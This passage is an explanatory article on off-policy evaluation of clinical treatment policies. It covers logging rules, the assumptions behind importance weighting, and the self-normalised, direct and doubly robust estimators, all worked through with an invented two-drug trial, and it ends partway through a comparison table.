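# Off-policy evaluation of treatment policies before clinical use, and its sensitivity to changes in the patient population

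## Treatment policies, logged data and the question asked of them

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well a new rule for choosing treatments would work, using records of patients treated under a different rule. Biostatisticians, econometricians and machine-learning researchers all work on it, often using different names for the same thing. For example, computer scientists use "policy" for what biostatisticians call a treatment regime, and "reward" for a patient's outcome.

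### Policies and records

A treatment policy assigns a probability to each available treatment, based on what a clinic knows about the patient beforehand. "Everyone over 65 gets the lower dose, everyone else the higher" is a policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. A policy can also be random, such as tossing a coin between two drugs, or tossing a coin weighted towards one drug for older patients and the other for younger patients. The notation π(t | z) means the probability that policy π gives treatment t to a patient with recorded characteristics z.

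Some treatment policies are written in guidelines, and others are produced by algorithms. Warfarin, a drug against blood clots, requires a suitable starting dose for each patient. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes policies that set this dose from demographic, clinical and genetic information. Bastani and Bayati learned these policies from a public dataset of 5,528 patients.

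A record needs three entries, (Z, T, Y), to help test a policy. Z is the context, meaning whatever the clinic recorded about the patient before the treatment decision. T is the treatment the patient got, and Y is the outcome, scored so that higher is better. For example, a record might describe a 71-year-old who got the standard drug and recovered. Nobody observes the outcome that the same patient would have had on the other drug, so where the new policy would have chosen differently, the analyst has to use similar patients who got the other treatment.

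The logging rule, which many papers call the behaviour policy, is the rule that assigned the treatments in the records. The target policy is the new rule being evaluated.

### Why old records come first

An algorithm could in principle learn a good treatment rule by trying options on patients and keeping what works, but some of those attempts would harm people. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives this as the reason why most reinforcement learning in healthcare, which learns decision rules from their results, is done offline on existing data. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of the same field, also finds that live testing is rarely possible because of the risk to patients.

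Learned policies can also make strange recommendations. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes a sepsis policy that recommended lower doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for severely ill patients than clinicians were giving. The policy was a black box, so it was hard to tell why it recommended this. Before anyone follows such advice, its developers need at least an estimate of how patients would do compared with current care. A 70% rate of good outcomes is an improvement only if the current rate is lower. If the estimate is favourable, the policy moves on to further testing, still well short of routine use.

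Data from a finished randomised trial suit off-policy evaluation well. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) treats a randomised trial as a source of data, logged under a fixed rule, that researchers can later use to evaluate other rules.

### Where known probabilities come from

Correcting for the difference between two policies usually requires the probability that the logging rule gave each patient the treatment they received. Ordinary hospital records don't include this probability, so the analyst has to estimate it with a model, even though some of the doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment are missing from the chart. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) shows how inaccurate such estimates can be. It used usage logs to estimate how likely an automated health coach had been to pick each tool and each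 style of reply. The estimates differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average for tools and 5 for styles.

When treatment is randomised, the investigators know the treatment probabilities because they set them. Hu and Wager (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, likewise consider a known logging rule a realistic assumption for experiments but not for observational data.

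The simplest source of logged data is a conventional randomised trial. ICH E20, a 2025 draft guideline on adaptive trials distributed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes fixed randomisation probabilities as typical. Every participant then has the same chance of receiving a given treatment, often one half.

In other trials, the chance of getting a treatment depends on the patient. In a British trial of the AZD1222 vaccine against COVID-19, participants aged 18 to 55 had an even chance of getting the vaccine or a control vaccine. *AZD1222/ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccination induces a polyfunctional spike protein–specific TH1 response* reports that those aged 56 to 69 were assigned to one dose of vaccine, one of control, two of vaccine or two of control in a ratio of 3:1:3:1, which gave them a 75% chance of getting AZD1222. *Correlates of protection against symptomatic and asymptomatic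 SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports a ratio of 5:1 in some cohorts. Caution can also lower the chance of treatment. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, imagine a trial that gives a novel treatment to one subject in five, but to only one in a thousand in a small high-risk group.

In response-adaptive trials the probabilities move while the trial runs. A common scheme works out, from the results so far, the probability ρ(a) that treatment a is the best one, and then assigns a to the next patient with probability

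ρ(a)^ψ / Σ ρ(a′)^ψ,

where the sum runs over all the treatments and ψ is a constant between 0 and 1. With ψ = 0 all treatments are equally likely, and with ψ = 1 the assignment follows ρ exactly. If the data favour one of two drugs by 0.8 to 0.2 and ψ is 0.5, the next patient gets the favoured drug with probability 0.67. Norwood, Yau and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*, extended this scheme to a long-running breast cancer trial that randomises patients within each tumour subtype. Covariate-adaptive randomisation has a different aim, as *CBARA* (2026) explains: it adjusts the chances to keep the treatment groups balanced on characteristics such as age.

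In an adaptive trial, the assignment probabilities are still known exactly because a computer calculated them. But each patient's treatment now depends on earlier patients' data, which complicates the statistics. The main concern in the draft guideline is response-adaptive trials in which the mix of patients changes over time. If early participants have a worse prognosis and are also more likely to get the control, the new drug will look better than it is.

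The third source is the micro-randomised trial, which randomises each participant at many decision points so that researchers can learn in what context an intervention works (*Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments*, 2025). Most are run through phone apps. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 350 new users of Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. At 8 PM each day for 30 days, the app randomly sent no message with probability 0.4, the standard reminder with probability 0.3, or one of 30 newly written messages with probability 0.3. Users were 3.5 times as likely to open the app in the next hour if they were sent a message (95% confidence interval 2.91 to 4.25).

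Designs of this kind set the probabilities in different ways. The text-message study in *Personalizing digital mental health* drew one of seven message categories and one of three time slots every day for 60 days, so each combination had probability 1/21. In *A Gambling Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention*, the probabilities depend on the participant's current state. Someone who qualifies for two kinds of support has a 37.5% chance of each, someone who qualifies for three has a 25% chance of each, and both have a 25% chance of no support. HeartSteps II, a study of physical activity, personalises the probabilities. According to its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, an algorithm updates the next day's probabilities each night based on how the participant has responded to walking suggestions. The system saves the probability used at each of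 five daily decision points for later analysis.

Trials that randomise each person repeatedly can collect many records from few people. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reports that the first HeartSteps trial had only 37 adults, but with up to five randomisations a day over 42 days, one person could contribute as many as 210 records. Researchers reuse such data to study strategies that nobody ran. In *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, Kim and Jang (2026) tested their selection method in five environments. Four had exact answers to check against, and the fifth, a micro-randomised trial in digital health, had real outcomes.

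### One decision, one outcome

When each record stands on its own, the setting is called a batch contextual bandit. A patient arrives with a context, gets one treatment and has one outcome, and the treatment has no effect on any later context. "Bandit" comes from the slot machine, where a gambler who pulls one lever learns nothing about what the others pay. "Contextual" means that some information is available before the choice, and "batch" means that the data are complete before the analysis starts. In the formal model in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), each record starts with a context and a reward for every possible action, drawn together. The logging rule then picks one action, and the log keeps only the reward for that action.

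Much treatment is instead a sequence of decisions, in which an early choice changes the patient's later condition and the effect of later treatments. In the breast cancer trial, for instance, a first-stage drug can alter how well the second-stage drug works. Evaluating a policy then means accounting for whole treatment histories, and Hu and Wager point out that, without further assumptions, this gets exponentially harder as the number of decisions grows.

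Micro-randomised trials fall between the two. An analyst can treat each evening's random draw as a separate decision, but the analysis then estimates only short-run effects. In the Drink Less trial, messages had a strong effect within the hour, yet users took about equally long to abandon the app whether they received a fixed daily message, random messages or none.

### The value of a policy

The value of a policy is the average outcome that a given population would have if everyone in it received treatment under that policy. It is easiest to build in two steps. For patients with context z, the conditional value is

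v(z) = Σₜ π(t | z) × E[Y | z, t],

where E[Y | z, t] is the average outcome of patients with context z who get treatment t. The policy value is then the average of v(z) over the population,

V(π) = Σ_z P(z) × v(z),

where P(z) is the share of patients with context z. These shares make up the patient mix. Off-policy evaluation is the task of estimating V(π) for the target policy from records that the logging rule produced.

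An invented trial of 1,000 patients illustrates this. It has two drugs and one context variable with two levels. The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so an average outcome is a success rate.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the trial | 800 | 200 |
| Success rate on the new drug | 80% | 30% |
| Success rate on the standard drug | 60% | 50% |
| Probability of the new drug under the logging rule | 0.5 | 0.25 |
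| Expected number on the new drug | 400 | 50 |
| Expected number on the standard drug | 400 | 150 |

The investigators were wary of the new drug in older people and gave it to them less often. The target policy gives it to everyone. Its conditional value is 0.80 for younger patients and 0.30 for older patients, so its value in this population is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70. Giving everyone the standard drug has a value of 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58. The new policy's value is 12 percentage points higher, even though it makes older patients worse off. A policy that kept older patients on the standard drug would have a higher value still, but the example uses the cruder policy because its average hides the harm to older patients.

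In a real trial nobody knows the success rates in the table, and the records do not show the 0.70 directly. The trial's own average is 0.65, which is the value of the logging rule that mixes the two drugs. Of the 450 patients on the new drug, 335 had a successful outcome. That rate of 0.74 is too high because older patients, who do badly on the new drug, are 20% of the trial but only 11% of those who got it. According to Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, the central difficulty of the field is that past data do not contain the treatments in the proportions that the new policy would use.

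A good estimator can correct that and recover 0.70, given some assumptions about how the data arose, but that figure applies to a population with four younger patients for every older one. Standard off-policy evaluation, as *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) describes it, covers the case in which only the policy changes between the data and the future. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) states that the future environment often doesn't match the past one, as this approach assumes. Trials choose their participants by strict criteria, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) notes that a treatment that proved effective in a trial may do less well in a local hospital with different patients. Singh and colleagues give the example of diabetics,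 whose ages may differ systematically between a large city hospital and a small rural one.

Suppose a second hospital considers giving the new drug to all its patients because of the trial's result. These patients may be older than those in the trial, or the drug may work differently on them. The hospital needs to know whether the new policy would still have a value of 0.70 there and still do better than the standard drug.

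## The factorisation of the data and the assumptions behind it

The second hospital needs a reason to believe the figure of 0.70 for the trial's patients, none of whom followed the target policy, before it can ask whether the figure holds for its own. The argument behind the figure splits the distribution of a record into three factors and replaces one of them. This argument is short but rests on five assumptions, several of which often fail in health data.

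### Three factors

The probability that a record has context z, treatment t and outcome y is a product:

P(z, t, y) = P(z) × P(t | z) × P(y | z, t).

P(z) is the patient mix, P(t | z) is the logging rule, and P(y | z, t) is the outcome law. The outcome law gives how often patients with context z who get treatment t have outcome y. In the invented trial, the probability that a record is of a younger patient who succeeded on the new drug is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32, so there should be about 320 such records among the 1,000.

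Any distribution over three variables factorises in this way, so the equation requires no assumptions. Standard off-policy evaluation does make one, which Singh and colleagues set out: a new policy changes P(t | z) and leaves the other two factors alone. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) applies the same idea to advertising on Microsoft's Bing search engine and calls it Markov factor replacement. *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) calls the policy change a soft intervention, because it changes how the clinic picks the treatment, whereas a hard intervention would fix one treatment.

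Parbhoo and colleagues also note that replacing a factor lets an analyst predict only how new patients will do on average, in the whole population or in a subgroup such as women. Working out whether a particular patient would have survived on another drug is harder, because it depends on unrecorded facts about that patient, which the analyst would also have to model.

### From the logged records to the policy's value

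Let Y(t) be the outcome a patient would have on treatment t, whether or not they get it, and let μ(t | z) be the logging rule's probability as the investigators have it on file. In this notation, the value of the target policy π is

V(π) = Σ_z P(z) Σₜ π(t | z) E[Y(t) | z].

The records lack Y(t) for patients who got something else, so the derivation has to replace it with quantities they do contain.

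(1) V(π) = Σ_z P(z) Σₜ π(t | z) E[Y(t) | z, T = t]

Here the patients with context z who got t represent everyone with that context. This is valid if there is no hidden common cause, which is something outside the recorded context that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors had picked the fittest younger patients for the new drug, for example, those patients would do better on it than younger patients in general.

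(2) V(π) = Σ_z P(z) Σₜ π(t | z) E[Y | z, T = t]

The factorisation uses the recorded outcome Y in place of Y(t), the outcome a patient would have under treatment t. This relies on the consistency assumption, which here means that a patient who got t under the logging rule had the same outcome that t would have produced under the target policy.

(3) V(π) = Σ_z P(z) Σₜ μ(t | z) × [π(t | z) / μ(t | z)] × E[Y | z, T = t]

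This line multiplies and divides by μ(t | z), so it requires overlap, meaning that μ(t | z) is above zero wherever π(t | z) is. Lines 1 and 2 also need overlap, because without it there are no patients with T = t to average over.

(4) V(π) = E[w(Z, T) × Y], where w(z, t) = π(t | z) / μ(t | z)

The average is now over the logged data, and w is the importance weight. This step works because the logged records have the distribution P(z) × μ(t | z) × P(y | z, t). That holds if the recorded probabilities are the true P(t | z), in other words if the treatment probabilities depended only on the recorded context.

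(5) V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ w(Zᵢ, Tᵢ) × Yᵢ

With independent records from one distribution, the average over n patients settles on the expected value as n grows.

In the invented trial, the target policy gives everyone the new drug. Younger patients who got it have weight 1/0.5 = 2, older patients who got it have weight 1/0.25 = 4, and everyone on the standard drug has weight 0. The 320 successes among these younger patients and 15 among these older ones have a weighted total of 320 × 2 + 15 × 4 = 700, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.70.

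The patient mix and the model of how outcomes depend on age are factors in both the target policy's distribution and the logged one, so they cancel from the weight and the analyst does not have to estimate either. As Bottou and colleagues note, each record then has to contain only the outcome and the variables that determine the factor that changed.

They also tested the method against a live system. Bing ads have to reach a minimum score to appear above the search results. For five weeks, the system multiplied those minimums by a random number with an average of 1, in an experiment covering 22 million result pages. The team reweighted these pages to estimate how lower or higher minimums would have changed the number of ads, clicks and revenue. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate set of pages, shown over the same weeks with minimums about 18% lower. The team had assigned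 page views to the groups at random, regardless of user, so that the experiment would fit the assumption that one page has no effect on another.

### What a known random rule guarantees

Randomisation protects against hidden common causes of treatment and outcome. Bottou and colleagues show the danger of such causes with figures from 1986 on two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%) and a less invasive operation in 289 of 350 (83%). But surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large stones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly chosen the less invasive operation for small stones, which are easier to treat. If the records include stone size, an analyst can treat it as context and weight the two sizes by their shares of all 700 patients. This gives 83% for surgery and 78% for the other operation, the reverse of the raw comparison.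 If the records omit stone size, the analyst cannot make this correction, however many patients there are. Even when stone size is recorded, some other unrecorded cause could affect both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

A random draw has no causes in common with the outcome, so it removes both known and unknown common causes. Kallus notes in *Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning* that assuming no hidden common cause is equivalent to assuming that some logging policy chose treatments with probabilities that depend only on the recorded context. With ordinary hospital records, the analyst has to assume that such a policy existed. In a randomised trial, the investigators wrote the policy themselves, so lines 1 and 4 both hold as long as the staff followed it.

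Overlap depends on the investigators' choices, since they can set a treatment probability to zero. Hu and Wager give the example of a fitness app that should send nothing while the user is driving. The resulting data can be used to evaluate a target policy that also sends nothing to drivers, but they contain no information on what happens when a driver receives a message. When the treatment rule is known, the analyst can check overlap before looking at any outcomes. Very small probabilities pass this check but give a few patients very large weights, which causes problems for the estimators.

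Randomisation does not make records independent or ensure that a treatment works the same way under the target policy as in the trial.

### Probabilities that change during the trial

Adaptive trials do not produce independent records. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, an app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Each of the 70 participants in the main trial had a toothbrush with sensors, and the app could send a prompt twice a day for 70 days. An algorithm set the probability of each prompt and was updated every Sunday on all participants' data so far. About five people joined every two weeks, so later participants' treatment depended on how earlier ones had brushed.

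Most of the derivation still holds. Suppose the rule in force at record i chose treatment t in context z with probability μᵢ(t | z), and the system saved the probability it used. Given everything that happened earlier, the term π(Tᵢ | Zᵢ) / μᵢ(Tᵢ | Zᵢ) × Yᵢ still has an average of V(π), provided that the new patient's context and possible outcomes do not depend on earlier patients. The estimate is therefore still right on average, but the dependence between records affects its error bars.

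The analyst has to use the treatment probability that applied at each decision. Suppose the invented trial had raised younger patients' chance of getting the new drug from 0.5 to 0.8 halfway through. In the second half, 320 of 400 younger patients would get the new drug and 256 of them would succeed, and the correct weight for each success would be 1/0.8 = 1.25. An analyst who kept using the original weight of 2 would estimate a value of 0.89 instead of 0.70.

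Liao, Klasnja and Murphy (2019), in *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health*, build both conditions into their method for analysing HeartSteps, the physical activity study. The treatment probabilities may depend on a participant's entire history so far, but the analyst must know them, and they must never fall below a fixed minimum. An earlier method required a logging rule that stays the same over time. Liao and colleagues point out that the rule changes when an algorithm updates it as data accumulate.

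### Effects that carry over

Oralytics would yield up to 140 decisions per person. Treating each one as a separate record works only if a prompt has no effect on what happens after later prompts. Bottou and colleagues call this kind of condition an isolation assumption and warn that it is only true up to a point.

The assumption that a new policy changes only P(t | z) can fail for notifications, because people get tired of them. Suppose an activity message adds 200 steps when the user has had few messages that week and none when they have had many, and that the logging rule sent few. The weighted average would then estimate a gain of 200 steps per message even for a policy of messaging at every opportunity, although that policy's users would soon ignore the messages. If the context z includes the number of recent messages, the new policy changes P(z), because users arrive at each decision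 having had more of them. Otherwise, the new policy changes P(y | z, t).

Hu and Wager describe an app that doesn't record a user's mood, which lasts for some time and affects how the user responds to messages. Randomising the messages stops mood from being a hidden common cause of message and response, but two records from the same bad week are still not independent, because the same mood affects both.

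One response to carry-over is to ask a narrower question, as in the main analysis planned for Oralytics, which estimates only the effect of sending a prompt on the brushing that follows. Another is to measure the carry-over. The Oralytics algorithm tracked how many prompts each person had received in the past week, and its measure of success included a proxy for the burden on the participant. Bottou and colleagues recommend tracking signs of user satisfaction, such as human ratings of ad relevance, as well as revenue. For a health app, the equivalent might be how many people mute or delete it.

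The alternative is to model the whole sequence of decisions. Liao and colleagues do this because the final HeartSteps study was to last a year, with about 2,000 decision points per person, and they wanted to estimate the long-run average step count, accounting for fatigue. This requires the further assumption that a participant's current state contains everything relevant about their past. They acknowledge that unobserved engagement and burden can violate this assumption, and urge researchers to record both through sensors or self-reports.

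### Treatments recorded at the wrong time

The factorisation also puts the context first, then the treatment, then the outcome. Hospital databases record events at irregular times, and researchers usually group them into fixed intervals of an hour or more. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found that 43 of 50 healthcare studies used data processed in this way.

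To test the effect of grouping data into time intervals, one study looked at intensive-care patients on insulin infusions and selected cases where a glucose reading came before a change in the insulin rate. The recommended way to group data is to take the context from the interval before the treatment. But if the reading and the change fall in the same interval, the processed record can show the reading after the change, as if it were a result. This happened to more than 70% of the pairs that shared an interval, even with one-hour intervals. A nurse who raised the insulin because of a high glucose reading then appears to have raised it for some other reason, and the insulin appears to have caused the high reading. In terms of the derivation, the processing has removed a cause of the treatment from the context and so created a hidden common cause.

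To measure the effect of grouping, Frost and colleagues simulated 30 patients with type 1 diabetes and trained three learning algorithms on the same data in original and grouped form. When the data were grouped into four-hour intervals, all three algorithms did worse than the policy that had generated the data. Yet off-policy evaluation on the grouped data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the algorithms achieved. When the data kept their original timing, the predictions were reasonably accurate. The simulation involved sequences of decisions, and the evaluation used a fitted model instead of importance weights, so the size of the error doesn't transfer to a single randomised decision. The same mechanism would apply, however, if a trial's database recorded a baseline measurement as taken after the treatment.

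Four-hour time steps are standard in research on treatment policies for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared step lengths and found that policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall, although the results depended on how they set up the learning.

### Recommendations that clinicians override

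In a trial, the computer may assign a patient the new drug while the doctor gives the standard one. T could then be either the drug assigned or the drug given, and neither choice gives the value the hospital wants.

Suppose that one in five younger patients in the invented trial is frail. The new drug works for 40% of frail patients and 90% of the others, which gives the 80% average in the table. Doctors can see which patients are frail, but the recorded context doesn't include frailty. They move all 80 of the frail younger patients who were due to get the new drug onto the standard one. Of the 320 younger patients who remain on the new drug, it works for 288.

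If the analyst uses the drug actually given, with the trial's planned probability of 0.5, the estimate is (288 × 2 + 15 × 4) / 1,000 = 0.64. If the analyst notices that only 40% of younger patients got the new drug and corrects their weight to 2.5, the estimate rises to 0.78. Both estimates are wrong because frailty has become a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome, and no single probability for all younger patients can correct for it.

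If the analyst uses the drug assigned, the randomisation is intact and the weights are correct, but the estimate is for a policy of recommending the new drug to doctors who override the recommendation as often as the doctors in the data did. The hospital may intend exactly that policy, but the estimate is a poor guide if its doctors will follow the recommendation more closely or have less experience in spotting frail patients. If the data include both the drug assigned and the treatment given, with the reason for any difference, the analyst can at least see how large the problem is.

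### What a data set has to preserve

All the weights depend on the probabilities, which are easy to lose. Trella and colleagues argue that a trial with a learning algorithm should save the probability used for every participant at every decision, every version of the policy, the data behind each update, and the version of the code. The protocol is not enough to reconstruct the probabilities. At each decision, the Oralytics system drew up a schedule for the full 70 days in case a phone lost contact. It used the participant's current state for the first day and a reduced set of information for the next two weeks, and after that it sent prompts with a fixed probability of 0.5. If any step failed, the whole schedule used 0.5. Two identical prompts could therefore have been sent with quite different probabilities. Estimating the probabilities afterwards is a poor substitute for recording them,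 as the 16-point errors for the automated health coach showed.

Data can also lose their usefulness when curators drop variables or merge categories to protect privacy before publication. The main theorem of Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, is that a policy's value can be recovered from the release if and only if, for each treatment, patients whom the release makes indistinguishable from one another have the same importance weight.

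The invented trial fails this condition if the curator removes age from the data. The public would see that 335 of the 450 patients on the new drug succeeded, and might also know the logging rule. Younger patients have weight 2 and older patients weight 4, but nobody could tell which successes came from which group. The target policy's value could be anywhere from 0.67, if none of the successes were among older patients, to 0.77, if all 50 older patients on the new drug succeeded. A trial a hundred times larger would leave the same range, because it still wouldn't show how many of the successes were among older patients.

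Lee and colleagues also give a formula for how bad the damage can be. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the widest range that a release can leave open is

min over c of max over z of Σₜ μ(t | z) × |w(z, t) − cₜ|,

where the maximum is over the contexts that the release has merged, and c is one number for each treatment, chosen to be as close as possible to all their weights. In the example, only the new drug's weights differ. The best c is 2.67, where 0.5 × |2 − c| and 0.25 × |4 − c| are both 0.33. With a less favourable patient mix and set of outcomes, then, removing age could leave a range a third of the whole scale wide.

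The theorem also implies that a curator could publish each patient's weight and outcome without the context. If the target policy is the same as the logging rule, every weight is 1 and the outcomes alone are enough. However, the weights work only for the policies the curator had in mind, so a new policy would need new weights.

The difference between two policies' values can be easier to estimate than either value. Suppose the logging rule is a fair coin toss, and one policy gives the new drug ten percentage points more often than another in every age group. If the released data omit patients' ages, the value of each policy may be uncertain, but the difference between them is a tenth of the average difference in outcome between the drugs, which can still be estimated from the release.

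Lee and colleagues tested these ideas on KuaiRec, a data set with nearly complete records of which users watched which videos. They began with a release that contained only two coarse facts about each user, then split its categories further. Splitting into up to 64 categories according to how the policies treat users narrowed the range for policy comparisons by a median of 93%. Splitting at random, or by general user features, narrowed it by 26% to 30%.

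A second test used step counts from HeartSteps. A later version of the study checks whether a person has taken fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes, and a policy that depends on this condition needs data that show whether it is true. When the researchers grouped the minute-by-minute counts into 5-minute blocks, they could no longer tell whether the condition was true at 6.4% to 6.9% of 6,590 time points, depending on where the blocks began. With 30-minute blocks, the range was 33% to 51%. Even without grouping, using the exact moment of the decision instead of rounding down to the minute changed the result at 86 time points. The researchers resolved every case by adding one number to the grouped data, the 40-minute total that the study had recorded at the time.

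## Estimating a new policy's value from the logged data

Several standard methods can estimate a new policy's value from the contexts, treatments, outcomes and logged probabilities. In the invented trial, each can give 0.70 for the new drug if treatments and outcomes occur exactly as often as expected. The methods differ in how much their estimates can vary by chance, and in how they perform when a model is wrong or when few patients received the treatment the target policy would give.

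Statisticians judge an estimator by how it would perform over many repeats of the same trial. Its bias is the gap between its average estimate and the true value. Its variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around that average, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and its square root is a typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

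### Importance weighting

The weighted average that came out of the factorisation is the simplest estimator:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Yᵢ, with wᵢ = π(Tᵢ | Zᵢ) / μ(Tᵢ | Zᵢ).

This estimator is also called inverse propensity scoring or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It averages over all n patients, including those with weight 0. In the invented trial, weighting younger patients on the new drug by 2 and older ones by 4 lowers the drug's estimated success rate from the raw 0.744 to 0.70.

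With known probabilities and overlap, this estimator has no bias, but its variance can be large. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, split the variance into three parts:

n × Var(V̂) = Var[v(Z)] + E[Var(w × E[Y | Z, T] | Z)] + E[w² × Var(Y | Z, T)].

Var[v(Z)] comes from which patients enrol, and is 0.040 in the invented trial. The middle term comes from the random draw of treatments. A younger patient contributes 1.6 on average if the draw gives them the new drug and 0 if it doesn't, and this variation adds 0.566. The last term is the unpredictability of outcomes multiplied by the squared weights, and adds 0.424. The total is 1.03, so the standard error is √(1.03 / 1,000) = 0.032. If all 1,000 patients had received the new drug, the standard error would have been 0.014.

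A common summary of the precision lost to weighting is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Here it is 1,000² / (400 × 2² + 50 × 4²) = 417, so the 450 patients on the new drug provide about as much information as 417 equally weighted ones. An analyst can calculate it before looking at any outcomes. It is only a rough guide, because it ignores how outcomes vary with the weights and leaves out the scatter from the draw. A plain average of 417 outcomes with a success rate of 0.70 would have a standard error of 0.022, well below the 0.032 for importance weighting.

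### Dividing by the total weight

Suppose the draw had given the new drug to 430 younger patients instead of 400, and 344 of them had recovered, which is still 80%. Importance weighting would give (2 × 344 + 4 × 15) / 1,000 = 0.748. The drug would be no more effective, but the estimate would rise because more patients than expected would have a weight above zero.

The self-normalised estimator, or Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

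V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢ Yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

With 430 younger patients on the drug, the weights add up to 1,060 and the estimate is 748 / 1,060 = 0.706. If the patient counts exactly match their expected values, the weights add up to 1,000 and the two estimators give the same estimate.

Self-normalising also stops the estimate's precision from depending on whether 1 stands for success or failure. With ordinary importance weighting, the same patients give a standard error of 0.032 if 1 means success and 0.028 if it means failure. The self-normalised estimator's standard error is about 0.024 either way.

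Dividing by a random total introduces some bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the invented trial it is about 0.0002, far too small to matter. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that in large samples, self-normalising is equivalent to subtracting a fixed baseline β from every outcome, weighting the differences and adding β back:

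V̂ = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (Yᵢ − β),

with β equal to the policy's true value. They prove that this is generally not the best baseline. The best is Cov(w, wY) / Var(w), which is 0.59 in the invented trial, and it lowers the standard error only from 0.0238 to 0.0234. The gain can be larger when the target policy is far from the logging rule. An analyst who estimates β from the same data brings back a bias of order 1/n, though splitting the data removes it. For very small samples, Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalising a stable default.

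*Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (Spear, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent variant, Kernel-WIS. It did better than self-normalised weighting mainly when the model of the logging rule was wrong, so it is less useful for a trial that recorded its treatment probabilities.

### The direct method

The direct method does without weights. The analyst fits an outcome model m(z, t), which predicts the average outcome for context z and treatment t, then applies it to every patient in the trial:

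V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ π(t | Zᵢ) m(Zᵢ, t).

In the invented trial, a model with a separate success rate for each age group predicts 320/400 = 0.80 for younger patients on the new drug and 15/50 = 0.30 for older ones. Averaged over 800 younger and 200 older patients, this gives an estimate of 0.70. A model that leaves out age predicts the raw success rate for everyone, so its estimate is 335/450 = 0.744. In a trial a hundred times larger, the standard error of the second estimate would fall from 0.021 to 0.002, but the estimate would still be 0.744.

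Real contexts have many variables, and the analyst rarely knows which of them matter or in what form. Dudík and colleagues add that the analyst usually fits the model without regard to the target policy, so it may be more accurate for treatments that policy would not choose than for those it would. In the invented trial, 150 older patients got the standard drug and only 50 got the new one. For older patients, a single model fitted to all the records would be influenced more by outcomes on the standard drug, which the target policy would never give them.

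The direct method is also less precise than it looks, because the variance that Dudík and colleagues give for it, Var[Σₜ π(t | Z) m(Z, t)] / n, treats the model as fixed. For the age-based model, this formula gives a standard error of 0.006. Including the uncertainty in the model's success rates, which are estimated from 450 patients, raises the standard error to 0.0215.

### The doubly robust estimator

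The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₜ π(t | Zᵢ) m(Zᵢ, t) + wᵢ × [Yᵢ − m(Zᵢ, Tᵢ)] }.

The sum over treatments is the direct method, and the rest of the formula is importance weighting applied to the model's errors instead of the outcomes. If the model predicts 0 for everyone, the formula reduces to importance weighting of the outcomes. If it predicts β for everyone, the formula is Jeunen and Gupta's baseline estimator.

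When the logging probabilities are known, the estimate is unbiased whatever the model predicts. For patients with context z, the weighted prediction wᵢ × m(z, Tᵢ), averaged over the random draw of treatment, is Σₜ μ(t | z) × [π(t | z) / μ(t | z)] × m(z, t). The logging probabilities cancel, leaving Σₜ π(t | z) m(z, t). The direct-method part added this same sum, so the two cancel and leave the average of wᵢ × Yᵢ, which is the conditional value v(z).

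Four models of success on the new drug show the effect in the invented trial:

| Model's prediction (younger, older) | Direct method | Doubly robust | Standard error of doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 30% (exact) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.0215 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.0237 |
| 0%, 0% (same as importance weighting) | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.0321 |
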